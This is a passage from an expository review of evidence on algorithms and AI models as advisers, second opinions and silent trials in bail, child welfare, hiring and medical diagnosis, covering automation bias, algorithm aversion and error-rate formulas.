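Kleinberg and his co-authors estimated that their algorithm could reduce failures, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did. It could instead jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more failures. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they depend on estimated outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail.

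One objection is that the algorithm had an easier task than the judges because it only had to predict. A judge may knowingly release a risky defendant because she thinks jail would make him lose his job and leave his children without a carer. Kleinberg and his co-authors tested some other aims and found that an algorithm could also reduce both rearrests, including those for violent crime, and racial disparities in jailing. They couldn't test aims that depend on facts missing from the records, such as who looks after a defendant's children.

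The economist Ashesh Rambachan used 758,027 New York bail decisions to test the objection that judges merely had other aims. Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he found the decisions of at least 32 percent of the judges inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. Roughly, no stable way of weighing the harms, combined with accurate predictions, could explain what those judges did. The test relies on the assumption that some facts in the file matter to a judge only as signs of risk. If that holds, the result is a good answer to the objection. The article adds that such judges might find machine learning helpful, but his finding doesn't establish this, because a judge who misreads risk may also misread advice about risk.

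### Randomising the advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from their trial of the PSA, the nine-factor scoring tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, a judge saw the scores and a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. In the other half, the judge decided without them. Arrestees didn't know which group they were in, so the advice could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

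Randomisation lets us compare the number of errors in two groups without knowing what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature release. In a group of 1,000, let *B* be the number who get cash bail, *F* the number who get a signature release and then miss court, and *M* the unknown number who would miss court if everyone got a signature release. There are *F* false negatives. Of the people on bail, *M* − *F* would have missed court, so there are *B* − (*M* − *F*) false positives. The total number of errors is therefore 2*F* + *B* − *M*. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, *M* is the same in both apart from chance differences, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

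For example, suppose a judge without the tool sets bail for 250 people, and 130 of the rest miss court. With the tool, the judge sets bail for 270, and 120 of the rest miss court. *B* rises by 20 and 2*F* falls by 20, so the total number of errors stays the same. Whatever *M* is, the tool has led to ten fewer missed hearings and ten more needless bails, and whether that is an improvement depends on the weights given to the two kinds of error.

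In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the tool and just under 76 percent with it. The share of people who got cash bail barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

They also estimated how the tool would have done alone, although it never decided a case. The tool was usually stricter than the judge, so most disagreements were over people the judge had released, whose behaviour was on record. The outcome was unknown only when the tool would have released someone the judge did not, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases in the group without advice. Calculating the result as if all of these people would have behaved badly, and again as if none would have, gives a range. D'Amour explains that data from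 both halves of the trial narrow this range further than data from either half alone.

Even with this allowance for the unknown, the tool alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. The judge did better on missed hearings if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, and on new violent crime if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. At lower ratios the data favoured neither, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also recommended too much bail when given the same facts as the tool, but it is far behind current models and had no access to the hearing or the rest of the file.

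The contrast with New York is smaller than it looks. The New York algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did, so the comparison tested which ranked defendants better. In Dane County, cash bail was recommended in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent, so the trial tested the local grid's threshold as well as the scores. A more lenient grid might have done better. But a stricter rule should at least catch more of the people who would cause trouble, yet the difference in false negatives was mostly not significant.

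The trial has the stronger design because it measured what a judge did with actual advice, but it also has limits. The analysis covers interim data from one county, around 40 percent of the enrolled cases. The same judge decided with and without the tool and may have learned from the scores what to look for, which would make the two groups more alike. The measure of success also leaves out mercy and family circumstances, as in New York.

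A trial like this can show when advice is worth giving. For new crimes, the analysis favoured showing the recommendation only when the scores for missed court and new arrest were relatively high and the violence flag was on. This would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

### When a combination beats its parts

Many experiments outside the courts have compared people alone, machines alone and the two combined. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, so that they could average results from experiments with different scales.

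Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than the better of people alone and the machine alone (*g* = −0.23). An organisation free to use whichever did better alone would therefore, on average, have done better than by combining them.

The right baseline depends on what the organisation is allowed to do. If the law requires a human decision, the relevant figure is the combination's gain over people alone, which is encouraging. If the machine could decide alone, an organisation that keeps a person in the process needs another reason to do so, such as accountability, or evidence that its particular combination is an exception.

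Exceptions are common and depend on whether people or the machine did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the machine did better, the combination did worse than the machine (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one series of experiments, which used the same interface, participant pool and level of machine accuracy. The last column of the table adds a simple calculation of how often at least one party would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

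| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People with the machine's advice | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 95% |

With the birds, people came close to the best result possible from combining their answers with the machine's. With the reviews, combining the answers could have helped a lot, but participants did little better than chance on their own and were apparently no better at deciding when to overrule the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. That explanation fits these results, though the experiments in their review weren't designed to test it.

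Some popular remedies, such as showing the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. The kind of task did matter. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or machine alone when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as they do in most decisions in courts and benefit offices. Combinations seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that estimate rests on 34 results and isn't distinguishable from zero. Only three experiments assigned some subtasks to people and others to the machine in advance. They averaged a small gain, which is also too uncertain to count for much.

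These are averages over very different experiments, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The results therefore apply mostly to machines as advisers and provide little evidence about machines as independent second opinions or gatekeepers. The averages also exclude tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone.

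Face matching is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses a group of earlier face-matching studies and notes that in all of them, people with a machine's help were no more accurate than the machine alone.

The pooled experiments also predate today's large language models. Machines have improved so much since 2023 that they probably now outperform people on many more tasks, and having a machine advise a person worked worst on tasks where the machine was better. But an agency still needs to test on its own cases, because its results may differ from the old average. Its staff may be experts, more like the bird-watchers than the review-readers, and a language model can discuss a file in ways that a system that only gives predictions can't.

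### Right once and right every time

A standard test gives a model each question once and counts the correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is right every time. It has 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions in a group differ in details like names, order or layout. To pass a group, a model had to answer each question four times and get all 16 answers right.

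The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, the usual measure, but passed an average of 86 percent of the groups. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on groups.

Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. An agency would have to handle these two kinds of error differently. It can look for consistent errors in advance and send such cases to a person. Unstable answers are what Sunstein calls noise, and running the file again may reveal them. A rerun won't reveal a consistent error, and another model might not either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle.

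The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 86 percent isn't an estimate of how models perform in ordinary office work. Individual raters got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row. A fair comparison would test staff with the same repetition.

People and models also did poorly on different kinds of question. In the larger set of draft questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. This difference is a promising basis for dividing work between them, provided the agency knows which kind of question each case contains.

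A model's settings also affect its results. Giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 more computation for reasoning raised the share of groups it passed from 35 percent to 68 percent. A buyer should therefore test a model at the setting they will pay for, run each test case several times, and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name or the order of the documents.

### The same scores, the wrong threshold

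A system's scores can stay accurate even when the threshold for acting on them becomes wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system in England's breast screening service. The researchers first used old scans from 115,973 women whose records covered the following 39 months. The system caught 54.1 percent of the cancers, and the first human reader caught 43.7 percent. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers found only later. Specificity was almost the same, at 94.3 percent for the system and 95.2 percent for the reader.

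The researchers then ran the system on new scans at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two screening services involved, it flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for recall, meaning further tests, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. Among the first 3,678 women, the system flagged about 440 and the readers 175. If the system had been used in real care, staff would have had to deal with hundreds of extra flags, most of them false.

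The system could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as it had on the old scans. Given one breast with cancer and one without, it would give the cancer the higher score about 98 times in 100. But the team had set the threshold using scans from around 2016, and by 2023 the system's scores were higher. Newer equipment may be part of the reason, since even among the old scans the system recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on one newer machine and 6.3 percent of those imaged on its predecessor.

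After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold. The system's recall rate fell to 6.7 percent at one service but only to 10 percent at the other, while the human first readers at both had a recall rate of 4.7 percent. Trials in which such systems affect women's care belong with the gatekeeper role, but this trial had already revealed a problem that testing on more than 100,000 old scans had not.

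### A trial run without effect

The London study used what engineers call a silent trial, or shadow mode. The machine processes real cases as they arrive, and someone records its output, but the people making the decisions never see it. This keeps their judgments independent of its output, so the records give a clean comparison between people and machine.

The log should include the software version, the threshold, the time and every case the machine couldn't process. In London, the researchers found two problems that would each have delayed a launch. The screening service's software couldn't write the machine's results back into the record, and it required a reason for each recall, which the machine didn't supply.

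A silent trial can measure some things much sooner than others. Every scan counts towards the recall rate, so two weeks were enough to see that it was too high. But cancers are rare, and screening detected only 73 among the 9,266 women in the trial. If a system caught 80 percent of those 73, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. Cancers that everyone missed take years to appear. The agency should decide beforehand how many cases it needs for each measurement, and what result would make it change the threshold or abandon the system.

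When people and the machine disagree, reviewers can examine the case without knowing which verdict was the machine's. Somebody also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output turns out to be right about something urgent. A hospital can hardly leave a probable tumour unreported until the study ends, but if staff act on the output each week, the trial is no longer silent.

A silent trial also doesn't solve the selective labels problem. A bank that runs loan software silently for a year still won't know whether the applicants its officers refused would have repaid. And since nobody sees the output, the trial can't show whether staff would follow, ignore or dispute it. If the machine is to be an adviser, the next step is to show its output to staff in a random half of cases, as in Dane County.

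## The machine as adviser: when people follow it and when they overrule it

An agency that uses a machine as an adviser needs to know whether the advice changes decisions and whether staff are right when they overrule it. It can't learn either from the rate of agreement, because a person and a machine working from similar facts often agree anyway. The Dane County judge's decisions, for example, matched most of the recommendations that the judge never saw. To measure the effect of advice, researchers have to compare similar cases that came with different advice or none.

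### Courts

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep those below a cut-off out of jail and prison. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at that point is probably due to the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and got sentences about 23 percent shorter than those just above it.

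The advice had an effect, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people it covered. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, reoffending didn't clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over the years.

Judges departed from the risk scores partly because of defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points. A sentencing judge may consider how much a 19-year-old is to blame, which the score doesn't measure, so the gap is underreliance only if the sole aim is to predict crime. Compliance also offered less benefit than the reformers had hoped, because even under ideal conditions the predictions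 explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

Virginia's judges got the score and the recommendation together, so either might have influenced them. Kentucky introduced the two at different times. Its judges already had access to a defendant's risk level, which was low for a score of 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24, according to a scale reproduced by the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, the state began to recommend against money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated the scores.

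Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail then rose by about 50 percent for these defendants. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently been doing in only about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Decisions without money bail also rose for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, by about 15 percentage points, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

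If the recommendation gave judges no new information about these defendants, it must have influenced them in some other way. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but state officials share the blame if the state recommended release. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The recommendation also showed judges which defendants the state wanted released, and some judges may have complied for that reason.

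Elections provide better evidence about how blame affects whether people follow advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The advice was no more informative before an election, but ignoring it was riskier for the judge.

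### Whether overrides add information or noise

How closely judges should follow a tool's advice depends on whether their overrides improve on it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The local tool recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release.

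A judge may override the tool only because she uses a different threshold for release, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how the 83 with the lowest scores would have behaved. For those she had detained, they extrapolated from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

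On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent of them did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 percent beat it. As in the New York study, the comparison held the release rate fixed, which may be why the tool did better against these judges than it did in Dane County.

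The good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To learn about the other information the judges were using, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts available to the tool. The good judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the other information they used was helpful. The bad judges did worse than theirs, and would have improved by sticking to their usual pattern and ignoring any information the tool didn't have.

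Some of what the bad judges added was noise. After some other defendant on release was arrested for serious violence, these judges detained more low-risk people, and misconduct did not detectably change. In a survey, they gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race, while the good judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

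A court can't use these results to keep the best 10 percent of its judges and bind the rest, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The judges also had little information. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, at which they seldom asked the defendant anything. A judge who hears from both sides at length is more likely to learn something that the score leaves out.

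### Public services and hiring

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information. They take calls about suspected neglect or abuse and decide whether to send someone to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-risk cases without a visit. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong figures, often zeros, into the calculation, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

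De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. The visits supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and for 15 percent of the rest.

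Staff had been paying attention to the tool. After it arrived, the share of highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Staff were also less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool wrongly put in the top group, compared with 66 percent of all the cases it put there.

Staff may never have noticed the fault, but they could still recognize a worrying case whatever number was on the screen. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records in the county's database, where the figures were correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's arrival would do as well, but nobody can answer that from these data.

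Which mistakes people resist seems to depend on which outcome they fear. Hotline staff corrected scores that might have left a child in danger more readily than scores that might have sent an investigator to a harmless family. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that when clerical errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations in Maryland, judges tended to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences but discounted mistakenly high ones.

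Admissions officers at a selective American university hardly reacted to whether they saw the higher or lower of two model scores for an applicant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models that gave 73 percent of 19,545 applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error extends to about 1.1 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest effect.

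Unlike Kentucky's judges, the officers got a score with no recommendation, and they also had essays and letters to read. Their indifference to the score could mean that they judged well or that they ignored useful information. We can't tell which, because admissions has no agreed right answer.

Discretion can also make decisions fairer or less fair. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues which found that staff in Allegheny County narrowed the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. In Kentucky, judges overrode the lenient recommendation and set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

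Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, they were, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. But the pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had put officials on their guard. If so, officials can apparently resist this bias when they are alert to it, which is encouraging, but the effect may not last.

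*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They followed both equally often, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. This kind of bias is hard to catch because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself, and the pattern shows only across many applicants.

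People can miss even large errors in a single case. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 participants could adjust recommendations in a prediction task. They were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was far off than when it was nearly right. They had no separate source of information like the hotline's family records, and people without a good estimate of their own can't easily tell a large error from a small one.

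The participants in these experiments had no stake in a real applicant or claimant. The available field evidence on hiring points to the opposite problem, too many overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who often overrode the algorithm's advice made worse hires.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers can safely plant errors in advice about invented or past cases. At first, they worried that doctors got too little out of language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these doctors had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the doctors without access. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the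 doctors without access.

Later trials have found larger gains, and also substantial harm from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using and checking AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 percent and the others 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three sound suggestions helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

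The doctors didn't have to look at the suggestions, but about 70 percent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had thirteen family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of cases with its help and 62.3 percent without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8 percent of the consultations where they saw it and 38.8 percent of those where they didn't. Some matches occurred without the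 doctors seeing the suggestion because hard cases mislead doctors and models alike. The 17-point difference suggests overreliance, but in a study this small it could be due to chance.

That baseline is a reason to read other figures cautiously. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When the model's top answer was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the same answer 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists may scrutinize a list less because it looks like a colleague's careful thinking. But the model was wrong on only four to seven cases, depending on the format, and these weren't all the same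 cases, so some may have been more misleading than others.

An experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found the steepest drop in accuracy when the advice was wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly.

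It may not matter much whether advice comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. Together with the Dutch experiments, this suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice.

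People can defer more to advice when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only the model was right at first.

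| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, citations are supposed to help readers catch errors, and here they often had the opposite effect. *From model failure to system harm* reports that, in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images highlighting what the system relied on also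 did not significantly protect the clinicians.

None of these experiments affected a real patient. In the Pakistani trial, half of the suggestions in one group were wrong, and a hospital would soon abandon a system that bad. Frequent errors exaggerate the average harm, but they may also make doctors more suspicious than they would be after a month of correct advice. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, so the average benefit is probably larger now. Doctors still miss errors in newer models' advice, however. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), half of the suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors, and just adding accuracy warnings to the suggestions raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

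### Why people follow and why they refuse

One mechanism is anchoring, the habit of starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting too little. It can persist despite direct evidence that the first answer was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had an AI system wrongly classify fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors then gave the treatment and saw results showing that all the patients were equally sensitive, yet they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

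An anchor does less harm when people have evidence from another source, as the hotline staff did. A doctor who has only a six-line case description and the advice is more likely to follow the advice if she can't interpret the description. Time pressure has a similar effect, because people can't use records they have no time to open. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance.

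Expertise partly protects people, as the mammogram figures show, but it makes them harder to help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. Years in the job are a poor measure of expertise, since the good and bad bail judges had equally long careers.

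Aversion often begins when people see the machine make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm err were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed the human alternative. This is a particular problem for forecasts of behaviour, because no method can reliably predict who will miss court or fail a course, so people often see even the best tool make mistakes. Judges get a distorted view of a tool's mistakes because they see them only among the defendants they release.

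Virginia gave judges a risk score for sex offenders, intended to permit longer sentences for the most dangerous, but sentences for the group fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. Several judges had told them that judges are blamed more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

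Making people answerable for their decisions can help or hurt. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which social accountability reduced automation bias, while judges facing an election relied more on the machine's advice and got no better results. A plausible explanation is that people check more carefully when they must defend how they reached a decision, and try to protect themselves from blame when they expect to be judged on one bad outcome.

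### Too much and too little at once

The same people can trust a machine too much and too little in the same session. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted, which is overreliance. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they did not adopt its answer in 61 of 171 cases, which is underreliance. If they had copied the model every time, they would have been right in 87.5 percent of cases instead of 82.6. That fits the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which advice worked worst where the machine outperformed the person.

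Telling these doctors to trust the model more would have raised their average score but led them to abandon more of their own correct answers, and telling them to trust it less would have done the opposite. They lacked a good way to tell when to accept the model's answer and when to keep their own, and a citation that seemed to support the model's answer was a poor guide.

People are most likely to rely too much on a machine's advice when they have no other information or no time to use it. Overreliance is also more likely when the machine recommends an action and people could be blamed for departing from it. Most laboratory experiments on wrong medical advice fit these conditions fairly well, except for the blame. Underreliance is more common among confident experts who forecast behaviour and have seen the tool fail. These experts often have a full case file, while the tool gives them only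 a score.

Some of what looks like underreliance in practice is disagreement about aims, as with Virginia's young defendants. An agency that wants its staff to comply in such cases has to settle that disagreement first. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could not use different aims as an excuse, because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes.

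### When to use an adviser, and how to tell that it is failing

The adviser role suits decisions in which people regularly learn something relevant that the machine can't, and have time to act on it. It also suits decisions that depend on a value judgment people ought to make themselves, such as how much mercy a young offender deserves. It is a poor choice when a reviewer sees only the file that the machine has already processed, has two minutes to read it, and is less accurate than the machine. Such a reviewer will mostly either accept the machine's advice or make the results worse by overruling it.

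The form of the advice should depend on its purpose. If an agency wants its offices to treat similar cases alike, Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommended action will do more to achieve this than a score. If it wants its staff to weigh each case for themselves, a score alone interferes less with their judgment.

The quality of people's overrides reveals more about whether the role is failing than how often they override. A low override rate isn't enough evidence of failure, because a good tool gives people few reasons to disagree. Suppose two judges with similar caseloads each release half of the defendants whom the tool recommends detaining. If 15 percent of the first judge's releases go wrong and 30 percent of the second's do, the first is probably using information that the score lacks. If every judge's results look like the second's, their discretion does little for the court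 except change the release rate.

Other warning signs appear in the pattern of decisions. Among people with the same score, staff may override the advice to the detriment of one racial group more often than others. Overrides may also rise after a frightening case unrelated to the defendant. Staff may consult the tool less every year, as Virginia's judges seemed to, which usually means they no longer find it useful. Records of computer use may also reveal overreliance, by showing that staff no longer open the original file before agreeing with the advice.

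An agency can also use the machine's faults to test whether staff are still using their own judgment. Whenever it discovers that the tool has been displaying wrong scores, it can recalculate them and check whether staff decisions followed the displayed scores or the corrected ones. In Allegheny County, decisions tracked the corrected scores more closely. If the next such fault gives the opposite result, the staff have stopped using their own judgment. The agency should run the check separately for people who never did the job without the tool, since they have had the least practice at working from the records.

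## The machine as an independent second opinion

Advice from a machine helps only if the person reading it can tell when it is wrong, and people often can't. An organisation can avoid this problem by having the person and the machine judge each case separately. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and records whether it needs a biopsy, while a program classifies the same photograph. If they agree, that decision stands, and if they disagree, a second dermatologist decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that at least one person agrees with every final decision made this way.

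### How it compares with advice

In a second paper, *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary advice. They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 human judgments, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. To simulate the arrangement, they paired people who had judged the same case without help, and took the second person's answer whenever the first person and the machine disagreed.

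The arrangement was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a second person in 20 percent of cases with expert colonoscopists and in 49 percent with people judging hotel reviews. In four of the datasets, some people received explanations with the advice. The arrangement did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews.

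Advice did worse because people mostly kept their own answer. When the machine's answer differed from theirs, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. They resisted wrong answers better than doctors did in most of the experiments with planted errors, perhaps because the people in most of these datasets had already judged the same case without help.

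The second person, or tie-breaker, saw neither answer. Tie-breakers chose the machine's answer 71 percent of the time when it was correct but rejected it only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they were worse than advised people at stopping the machine's errors. The arrangement was still more accurate overall than advice because the machine was right in 77 percent of cases. When the machine was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice, which matters to an agency mainly worried about a faulty machine.

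### The two formulas

Let *h* be the share of cases that a person gets right alone and *m* the share that the machine gets right. If their errors are unrelated, the accuracy of the arrangement with a tie-breaker is

*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The first term covers cases that both the first person and the machine get right. The second covers cases where the machine is wrong but the first person and the tie-breaker are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the machine and the tie-breaker are right.

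For advice, let *r* be the share of wrong contrary advice that people reject and *a* the share of correct contrary advice that they adopt. The accuracy is then

*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*r* + (1 − *h*)*ma*

Suppose people are right 80 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 cases, with *r* at 80 percent and *a* at 34 percent. The last column replaces the tie-breaker's assumed accuracy of 80 percent with the rates that Berger and colleagues observed.

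| First person and machine | Cases | Right with advice | Right with a tie-breaker, unrelated errors | Right with a tie-breaker, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
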